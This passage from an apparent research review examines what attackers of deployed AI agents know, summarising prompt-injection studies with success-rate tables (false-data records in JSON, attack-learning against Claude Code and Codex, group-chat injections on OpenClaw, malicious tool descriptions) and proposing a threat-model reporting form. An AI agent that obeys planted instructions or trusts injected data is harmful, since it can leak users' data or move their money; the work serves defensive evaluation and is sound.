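The percentages are consistent with only 15 attacks per model, but the pattern is clear. On every model, the attack worked at least a third of the time with the right label and never without it. The labels in the test used six random characters. If each can be any lower-case letter or digit, there are about 2.2 billion possible labels, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one. Such a label also meets Carlini and colleagues' standards for a good secret, because the framework replaces it automatically and an attacker can't learn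 it in advance by questioning the product.

An attacker doesn't always need to know the exact format. When the tool results were in JSON, planted text with various kinds of incorrect punctuation fooled GPT-5.2 in 36% to 43% of cases. Imitating a complete record mattered more. Across the six models, complete records succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases and fragments in 12% to 20%. Exact punctuation mattered more on web pages than in JSON. On web pages, GPT-5.2 accepted every correctly formatted imitation but only 20% to 53% of the inexact ones.

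Choi and colleagues also ran full agents on a version of AgentDojo that they had changed to use JSON. With GPT-5.2, 0.2% of the benchmark's 935 ordinary injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that planted false data. The two sets of attacks had different goals, so knowing the format can't be assumed to explain the whole gap. But the results show that a model can ignore almost every planted command and still trust planted data. Adding random characters to the names of data fields reduced the success rate of the false-data attacks only to 28.7%. Some of the attacks that still worked added an extra item to a list, such as a false transaction, which the agent included when calculating a total.

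The demonstrations on real products show that these attacks can work, but not how often. They also required the user to make a suitable request, such as asking a coding agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer.

### Practising on two production frameworks

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a program that learns a product's weaknesses. The program proposes an explanation of why an agent might fail, writes and runs an attack to test it, and studies the full record of the run. It keeps the explanations that repeated tests confirm. For each new case, it uses them to write a single attack and gets no feedback on the result.

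The targets were Claude Code and Codex, running models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek instead of the vendors' own. The results therefore apply more to the two frameworks than to the products most customers use. The agents ran in a sandbox and acted without asking for approval, so no user could stop an attack.

The attacker knows which agent and model he is attacking, the context of the task and the goal of the attack. He can read the public description of the tools and any files that the agent's workspace exposes. He cannot see the model's internals, the private instructions or the safety mechanisms. During practice, he sees what the agent does and whether each attack works. The program used between 28 and 100 practice attempts for each combination of framework, model and benchmark.

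On the new cases, its attacks succeeded an average of 47.0% of the time across quite different attackers, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods.

| Benchmark | Who the attacker is | Benchmark's own attacks, unchanged | Attacks written after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | The user | 60.0% | 76.1% |
| AgentDyn | Someone who controls outside content | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| DTap | Either | 42.9% | 42.2% |

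The AgentDyn result is more relevant to an outsider than the overall success rate of 47.0%. Practice nearly tripled the success rate on AgentDyn but made no difference on DTap. The benchmarks' own attacks averaged 37.0%, better than any rival method, so an attacker could do fairly well against these frameworks without studying them first.

A better writing model may explain part of the new method's lead. The method used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while its rivals generated their practice attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison against DeepSeek's model, using Qwen as the writer for their own method and four of the rivals. Their method tied for first on AgentHazard and came first on DTap by one case out of 98, but still led by six cases out of 56 on AgentDyn.

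Practising on the wrong framework lowered the attacker's success rate by six to nine percentage points. Explanations learned on Claude Code succeeded 37.7% of the time on Codex, compared with 43.9% for those learned on Codex itself. Explanations learned on Codex succeeded 40.8% of the time on Claude Code, compared with 50.0% for those learned there. On AgentHazard, explanations learned on a different model kept 88% of their usual success on average, although in one combination the rate fell from 71.1% to 43.3%. An attacker's practice copy can evidently be useful even if it differs from the victim's system.

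### A live agent with test accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a real virtual machine. The agent had working email and chat accounts, web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, all under the researchers' control. This setup is less artificial than a simulation because an email the agent sends can actually reach an outside address.

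The benchmark's 169 cases place attacks in group chats, emails, local files, online tutorials and code repositories. The attackers' goals include sending private data to an outsider, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. The table shows the attack success rates for the five models.

| Where the attack was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
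|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Zhao and colleagues traced the group-chat result partly to the framework. OpenClaw passed messages from any group member to the model under the same role as the owner's messages, but marked emails and files as tool results. An attacker could learn this from the public code without testing anything. Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Excluding group chats, the attack success rate would be 3 out of 154, or 1.9%.

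Readers have to infer the attacker's knowledge from the set-up. Some of the planted texts refer to features of OpenClaw, such as its skills and the way it condenses long conversations, so the attacker is familiar with the product. The researchers chose ten of their twelve attack techniques from 77 templates after pilot runs, which gave them feedback before the main test. In the main test, they report running each case once, and they did not revise texts that failed.

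In a group chat, the attacker also doesn't need to guess the user's task, because he addresses the agent directly and his message starts it working. For the other attacks, the researchers chose a user request that leads the agent to the planted text. For emails, the user asks the agent to check the latest five messages and reply. For local files, the user asks it to complete every item on a list that includes the attack. This request comes close to authorising the attack, which may help to explain the high success rates on some models. It cannot fully explain them, because the user also asks the agent to follow the steps in the online tutorial, and attacks placed there never succeeded on four of the five models.

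### From ignorance to knowledge

An outsider who knows nothing at first can learn a lot by becoming a customer. Suppose the attacker in the mailbox example finds out which commercial assistant the firm uses, buys the same product and connects it to a mailbox of his own. He can then run trials, sending the malicious email from one account and making the employee's likely requests from another. This gives him the detailed feedback that many papers assume, although only on his own copy. He then needs only one attempt on the firm's assistant. A single customer could run the 28 to 100 practice attempts in *Agent Hacks Agents*, though a vendor that monitors accounts might notice them.

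An attacker who targets a particular firm has to find out which assistant it uses, and may find that the firm built its own. An attacker who doesn't care which firm he attacks can skip this step. He can choose a product he already knows and leave a malicious page or review where any of its users might come across it.

What an attacker learns can also go out of date if an update changes the model, the data format or the defences. OpenAI's random labels show that a small change to the framework can make this kind of knowledge useless. But the losses Mao and colleagues measured when moving between frameworks suggest that many weaknesses would survive a more modest change.

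### What stays hidden

An attacker who buys the product does not learn the victim's request, the contents of the victim's mailbox, any extra tools the firm has connected, or whether the user has turned off requests for approval. The approval setting can determine whether an attack succeeds. Mao and colleagues turned approvals off. In the demonstrations by Choi and colleagues, approvals were on, but the requests gave the user too little information to spot the attack. Claude in Chrome, for example, asked for permission to click without identifying which button it would click.

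An attacker who doesn't know what data the victim has can partly make up for this by having the agent search for it. One attack goal in LivePI is to have the agent search the computer for files related to cryptocurrency and email the findings. The attacker doesn't have to know what the files are called or whether any exist. In the mailbox example, the attacker could ask for a summary of recent messages without knowing any subject lines. The attacker could not use this method to change the amount on a particular invoice, because that requires knowing which payment the agent is about to make.

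How much an attacker needs to know depends on the goal. The near-target attacks in NTBench require knowing the correct answer to the user's request, which an outsider rarely would. Stealing whatever looks valuable, deleting files or collecting a small payment requires much less knowledge, and these are the kinds of malicious goals that Google, Forcepoint and Zscaler found on the web.

### Which assumptions the evidence supports

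The reports from the web support a threat model in which the attacker has no special access to the model, knows the framework only in general terms, and chooses or guesses the type of task. None of the attacks they describe required the attacker to have gradients, know the exact wording of a request or watch the agent work. The reports also contain little evidence that attackers had practised against a particular defence.

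The product tests justify assuming that attackers know more about the framework. An attacker can learn a commercial agent's data formats and visible behaviour by buying an account, so a developer shouldn't count on keeping them secret. This agrees with the worst-case argument for publicly known designs, but it applies only to the features that all customers' copies share. Neither kind of evidence supports assuming by default that an outsider knows the victim's exact request and data.

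The web reports are also biased towards crude attacks. Google and Forcepoint searched for well-known phrases, which a carefully tailored injection would probably not contain. In a benchmark by Choi and colleagues, Meta's filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected 326 of the 935 ordinary injections (34.9%) but none of the 108 attacks that planted false data. A search using that filter would find only the ordinary injections, even if both kinds were equally common on the web.

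Google's archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a crawl of public pages cannot include private email. It would miss an attacker who studied one firm's assistant and sent a single message to one employee. The reports are therefore good evidence that poorly informed attackers exist, but they provide very little evidence of how many well-informed ones there are.

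## How to state a threat model so that attacks can be compared

Attackers of deployed agents seem to know much less about the user's task than many benchmarks assume, although they could easily learn more about the framework. Readers therefore need to know which assumptions produced an attack's success rate before they can apply it to a deployed agent or compare it with another attack's. Existing guidance covers only part of what a paper needs to state.

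### Existing guidance

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to decide why they are testing before they decide how. The purpose may be to protect a system from real attackers, to find out how badly it can fail, or to measure progress towards human abilities. A test of a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model will differ greatly from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. They also ask anyone who attacks a published defence to stay within the threat model its designers stated. An attack outside that model may be useful research, but it does not break the defence, because the designers never claimed to resist it.

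The guide is mainly about image classifiers, whose attackers typically start with an image and may change each pixel by a limited amount. An agent's attacker can usually write whatever he likes, but only in certain places and often without seeing the user's request. An attacker altering an image already has the input, and the guide has no separate heading for knowledge of the request.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven defences for image classifiers, notes that researchers often use a single term, such as "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" or "no-box", for several slightly different threat models. It proposes assuming, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. For an agent, "query access" is also ambiguous, since it could mean access to the language model, an account on the same product,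 or a conversation with the victim's own assistant.

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the type of machine learning and the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. The stage matters for agents because corrupting a model's training data requires different access from sending an email to the finished assistant. In a set of slides, Vassilev, who helped write NIST's taxonomy, divides attacker knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. The slides also show a business chatbot with the language model, orchestration software, external applications and data sources as separate parts. A single scale of attacker knowledge doesn't fit a system with so many parts.

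CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection. Its definition covers the attacker's position and general aim, but not what the attacker knows. It mentions only malicious instructions, so it also leaves out the kind of planted false data that Choi and colleagues tested.

CAISI's tests have focused on the attacker's effort, through new attacks and repeated attempts. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by a software company, concludes that real attackers are much more likely to succeed than single-attempt tests suggest, because they can try many times. This applies only to attackers who can repeat their attempts. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that CAISI has since asked companies how they measure agent security, to help it develop guidelines and evaluation methods.

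*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and presents a scheme designed for agents that describes an attacker along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Outsider, user with limited access, supply chain | Which text the attacker can change |
| Knowledge | Black-box, grey-box, white-box | Which part of the system the term refers to, and the user's task |
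| Goal | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | The specific outcome that counts as success |
| Persistence | One interaction, or a campaign over several sessions | The number of tries and the feedback from each |

These values allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, but attackers with very different chances of success can still fall into the same one. Hofer and colleagues gave one attacker the exact task and another only a set of practice cases. Both knew the agent's design but not the model's weights, so both are grey-box outsiders under Chu's definitions. With the weaker writing model, the attacker who knew the exact task succeeded more than three times as often on Qwen3-4B as the one who had only practice cases.

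Persistence is a useful addition to the five items of knowledge. A false record that an attacker puts into an agent's long-term memory might cause harm weeks later, in an unrelated session. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks with such a delay.

### A reporting form

The form below combines the headings in this guidance with the differences between attackers that affected results in the experiments on AgentDojo, tool selection and deployed products. It is not a published standard. Each item needs only one line.

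| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Goal | The exact outcome the attacker wants |
| Position and write access | Who the attacker is, where he can write, and whether his text remains for later sessions |
| Model access | Weights, probabilities, text or nothing, for each model in the system |
| Framework knowledge | Prompt templates, tool schemas, data formats and orchestration |
| Task knowledge | The exact request and data, typical requests, the domain or nothing |
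| Defence knowledge | The full design, the fact that a defence exists, or nothing |
| Feedback | What the attacker sees after a trial, in practice and on the real target |
| Number of tries | How many texts he tests in practice and how many he sends to the target |
| Computing budget | Hardware time, number of model queries, and which model writes the attacks |
| Unit counted as a success | A run, a case or a scenario, how many attempts it includes, and who or what judges it |

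For the second item, Chu's list of the people and systems an agent depends on is more helpful than "insider" and "outsider". The list includes the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers, and anyone who contributes content to the agent's surroundings. A supplier of one tool and a supplier of the system prompt would still need separate entries because they can change different text.

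The lines on feedback and tries separate practice from the real attack because an attacker can have many tries with feedback in practice, but only one try and no feedback in the real attack. Hou and colleagues' attacker learned from hundreds of practice cases and then sent a single text. A form that recorded only "one attempt, no feedback" would make him look much weaker than he was.

The next table shows the completed form for two attacks on GPT-4o. The first is the standard template Debenedetti and colleagues used in AgentDojo, and the second is the text-only version of ToolHijacker, in which the attacker publishes a malicious tool.

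| Item | AgentDojo's standard template | ToolHijacker, text-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One of 27 harmful actions, such as emailing a security code to an outsider | The agent picks the attacker's tool for a chosen type of task |
| Position and write access | An outsider who writes in marked places in tool outputs | A supplier who writes one tool's description |
| Model access | None, but he knows the model's name | None to the target, text from a stand-in |
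| Framework knowledge | None | He knows that the agent retrieves tools and then selects one, and may have its prompt template |
| Task knowledge | The user's name; the benchmark uses the request to place the text | The type of task, but not the wording |
| Defence knowledge | None, with no defence running | None, with no defence running |
| Feedback | None | From the stand-in only |
| Number of tries | One text per case | One published description, after practice |
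| Computing budget | Almost none | About 19 model queries per description |
| Unit counted as a success | One of 629 cases, judged from the final state of the environment | One request for which the model names the tool |
| Success rate | 47.7% | 96.7% (MetaTool library) |

ToolHijacker's success rate is about twice AgentDojo's on the same model, but that doesn't make it twice as strong an attack. ToolHijacker's attacker has a tool in the agent's tool library and succeeds as soon as the model selects it, whereas AgentDojo's attacker has to get the agent to complete an action. A company that installs no third-party tools would have little reason to worry about ToolHijacker's rate.

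The form also brings out assumptions that a short label, such as Shi and colleagues' "no-box", would hide.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Researchers who compare a new attack with an old one should give both attackers the same knowledge, number of tries and computing budget, and run both attacks on the same cases, model and software. A benchmark's name is not enough to identify the test, because versions can differ. For example, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's copy of AgentDojo corrects errors in the original tasks, and the original's maintainers have adopted most but not all of those corrections.

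Suppose a paper presents a new attack that succeeds in 45% of 1,000 cases, compared with 30% for an older attack. The new attack's program received the user's request, but the older attack's program did not. Another team then runs each attack both with and without the request and gets these invented results.

| Attack | Without the user's request | With the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 46% |
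| New | 29% | 45% |

The 15-point lead in the paper splits into two parts:

45 − 30 = (45 − 29) + (29 − 30) = 16 − 1.

The request raised the success rate by 16 points, while the new method lowered it by one, which is well within the margin of error of about four points. The paper would have correctly reported that 45% of its attacks succeeded but wrongly credited the method, a mistake the two missing runs would have revealed.

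A researcher can cover the whole form with few tests by changing one item at a time. If the researcher either grants or withholds each of the five kinds of knowledge, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible attackers. Testing one of them, plus the five that each differ from it by one item, requires only six. But this can mislead when one item affects the value of another, as the choice of writing model affected the value of task knowledge in Hofer and colleagues' tests. Where two items seem likely to interact, the researcher should test all four combinations.

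For task knowledge, results at several levels are more useful than a single comparison. In the mailbox example, the attacker might know nothing about the agent's work, know only that it handles email, have a list of typical requests, know that the employee will ask about the invoice, or see the whole conversation up to the point where his own email appears. The success rates at these five levels would show where extra knowledge starts to help. Evaluations that fix one level, as the Gray Swan competition and NTBench do, leave readers to guess the success rates at the others.

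Such a series also checks the quality of the attacks, because the best possible attack never gets worse as the attacker's knowledge increases. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for a fault in the white-box attack if a black-box attack does better. Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 give reason for a similar check, since attackers who knew the exact task succeeded in fewer cases.

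Earlier attacks also need the same tuning as the new one. Researchers tend to spend more time on their own method and may run earlier ones with default settings. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack's default settings suit the defences it was first tried on and may fail on others. They ask researchers to report every setting and how they chose it. They also suggest doubling the number of search steps. If the success rate rises, the original search was too short. For attacks on agents, the choice of writing model is one of these settings, as the comparison of AutoInject with the black-box search by Hofer and colleagues showed.

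When a paper tests several attacks, it can summarise them in two ways. Let *s*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds on case *x* and 0 if it fails. The paper can report the average for the single best attack, or take the best attack for each case and then average:

max<sub>*a*</sub> mean<sub>*x*</sub> *s*(*a*, *x*) ≤ mean<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> *s*(*a*, *x*).

Carlini and colleagues prefer the right-hand figure for judging a defence because it counts every case that any attack can break. In AgentDojo, the left-hand figure is 47.7%, from the standard template, and the right-hand figure is 57.6%, from the "Max" attack. A paper that reports the right-hand figure should explain, in the lines on feedback and tries, how an attacker could achieve it.

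### The same text in two places

Sakib and colleagues followed the one-item rule closely when they moved the same injection between a tool's output and its description. They kept the user's tasks, the attacker's goals, the other tools and the checks for success the same. The table shows five of their 13 models, with success rates averaged over AgentDojo's four environments. Rank 1 is the most resistant model.

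| Model | Success, tool output | Rank | Success, tool description | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1 | 29.4% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 2 | 74.6% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 5 | 4.8% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 12 | 6.8% | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 13 | 53.6% | 12 |

In the experiment, 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 45% (95% interval 40% to 53%), changed order between the two rankings. About half would change order if the rankings were unrelated. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is (43 − 35)/78 ≈ 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A buyer who chose a model by its resistance to attacks in tool outputs would therefore learn almost nothing about its resistance to attacks in descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash is in 11 of the 35 pairs that changed order, but without it 24 of the remaining 66 pairs still change order.

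The rankings are much less stable than the overall level of risk. For each model, Sakib and colleagues compared the attack success rate in tool outputs with the rate in whichever place had the higher one in each environment. Testing only tool outputs understated the success rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average. Testing one place therefore produces a small error for most models and a very large one for a few, and the developer can't tell in advance which to expect.

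An attacker could learn a lot from a few trials. Sakib and colleagues simulated a tester who tries five pairs of tasks and goals in both places, then uses the place where more attacks succeed for the rest of the test. The average success rate was 44.1%, compared with 37.5% from testing only outputs and 46.5% from always knowing the more vulnerable place. Results for the same model in other environments also helped, identifying the more vulnerable place 77% of the time, but results for other companies' models did not.

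Conclusions about defences also depended on where the attack was placed. On three models in the banking environment, repeating the user's request lowered the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, while the rate for attacks in tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withholds tools after reading their descriptions stopped every attack in both places, but agents using it completed 27.1% of their ordinary tasks, down from 64.6% without it. Chu argues on theoretical grounds that a defence that reads only one layer of an agent cannot detect text placed only in another. This is almost true by definition, but the result for repeating the request shows that it matters in practice.

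All the study's main tests used one style of injected text, so a different style might produce different rankings. Five of the models faced 403 cases in each place and the other eight faced 175, which makes comparisons between the two groups less exact. Sakib and colleagues also ran a small test outside AgentDojo, with four scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 were weaker in the same places as in AgentDojo, but Llama 3.3 70B reversed its pattern, with attacks succeeding 25% of the time in outputs and 75% in descriptions. The weaker place may therefore depend on the tasks or the framework as well as the model.

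The ranking a company needs depends on its attackers. The stranger in the mailbox example can put text only in a tool's output, so the ranking for outputs applies to him. A company that installs tools from outside suppliers needs both rankings.

### From a success rate to a chance of harm

Even a well-described success rate usually covers only the last of three steps. The agent has to read the attacker's text, it has to do so during a task that suits the attack, and the attack then has to work:

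chance of harm = (chance that the agent reads the content) × (chance that the task suits the attack, if the agent reads it) × (chance of success, given both).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant in the mailbox example opens 10% of the malicious emails that attackers send. In 20% of those cases, the employee has asked for something that suits the attack, such as paying a bill. The attack then succeeds 40% of the time. The chance of harm from one email is

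10% × 20% × 40% = 0.8%.

Out of 1,000 such emails, the assistant would open 100. Of those, 20 would arrive during a suitable task, and eight of the 20 would do harm. AgentDojo and the task-tampering benchmark deliberately fix the first two factors at or near 100%, so their results estimate only the third. A reader who took the 40% as the chance that any given email does harm would overestimate that chance, which is 0.8%, by a factor of 50.

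The calculation works even if the three events aren't independent, as long as the researcher measures the second and third factors only in cases where the earlier steps occurred. An attack that works on 40% of all tasks may work on a far higher share of the suitable ones, or on a lower share if users watch payments more closely than summaries.

Different lines of the form affect different factors. Write access largely determines the first factor, whether the agent reads the text. The agent will almost certainly read a message sent to it directly in a group chat, but it may never read a post on an obscure web page. Task knowledge affects the second factor, because an attacker who knows what users ask for can choose a suitable goal or topic. If this raised the second factor from 20% to 60%, the chance of harm would triple to 2.4% without any improvement in the text itself. Access to the model,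 knowledge of the defences and feedback mostly affect the third factor.

A low chance for each email can still mean a high risk overall. If an attacker sends one email to each of 100 firms and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of them suffers harm is

1 − (1 − 0.008)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%.

When firms use the same assistant, their outcomes won't be independent, because a text that fools one copy will probably fool others. The expected number of harmful cases is still 0.8 per 100 emails, but the cases are more likely to happen together. A firm should use the 0.8% rate to estimate its own risk, while the company that sells the assistant has to consider the chance that many customers are harmed at once.

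The first two factors are hard for outside researchers to measure. The operator can estimate them better, using records of how often the agent opens outside content and what users had asked it to do at the time. An attacker who learns the habits of a product's users can raise both factors.

### Is the form too much work?

A clearly described threat model can still leave out the user's request or the number of tries, so ten more lines can help even in papers that already describe their threat models. Researchers might object to the added paperwork because existing descriptions are mostly clear. Hossain and colleagues scored 85 papers on agent security and gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5 for the clarity of their threat models, but only 2.9 for real-world applicability. These scores are the reviewers' own judgements.

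A complete statement can be short. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) covers Carlini and colleagues' three headings in a few sentences. The attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, can change only the input of the running model, and sees the model's weights, activations and gradients. A threat model for an agent needs more lines because an agent has more parts, but the researchers already had to decide what each line says to run the experiment.

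A more serious objection is that people fill in forms without thinking. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on training classifiers, answers Carlini and colleagues' checklist point by point in an appendix. Where the checklist asks for a precise threat model, the paper mostly lists components that the defence lacks, such as a detector, and doesn't state what the attacker wants or can do. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and warn that following it blindly will probably do more harm than good. The ten lines here can also be filled in without thinking, so a reviewer still has to check that the answers match the experiment.

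A researcher with a small budget could skip most of the extra runs, which cost more than filling in the form, and still report the attacker's position, knowledge and unit of success. Readers would then at least know which comparisons they can't make.

### Do realistic settings underestimate future attackers?

Another objection is that a threat model based on current attackers will soon be out of date. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to test a defence against an attacker who doesn't know it exists, except to establish a bare minimum. They also say that few reasonable threat models would allow an attacker 100 steps of computation but not 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients* similarly argues that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

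These arguments are convincing for work that the attacker does in private, but less so for tries on a live system. Sending 1,000 emails to one employee is much riskier than sending ten, however fast the attacker's computer is, because each email is another chance for somebody to notice. The form has separate lines for computing budget and number of tries so that a researcher can assume a generous computing budget without assuming unlimited access to the victim.

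The objection is also a reason to report more than one setting. A paper could give one result for an attacker who fits the current evidence and another for an attacker who knows the agent's design and defences. It could also give the date on which the first attacker was judged realistic. The dispute over worst-case tests would then matter less, because developers would have a figure for each purpose. If attackers improve, readers can rely more on the second result.

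The formula for harm also covers such changes. Suppose attackers in the invented mailbox example learn which tasks are common and practise on their own copies of the assistant. The second factor might rise from 20% to 60% and the third from 40% to 70%. The chance of harm would then be 10% × 60% × 70% = 4.2%, about five times the original, even though the attackers still reach the same share of inboxes.

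Some assumptions will go out of date faster than others. Anyone who can buy access to a better language model can use it to write attacks, so a result obtained with a weak model may soon underestimate ordinary attackers. Better models don't let an outsider see the employee's request, but in Hofer and colleagues' experiments, using a stronger model to write the attacks made up for not knowing the request. A threat model that relies on the attacker not knowing the task therefore needs new tests whenever much better writing models become available.
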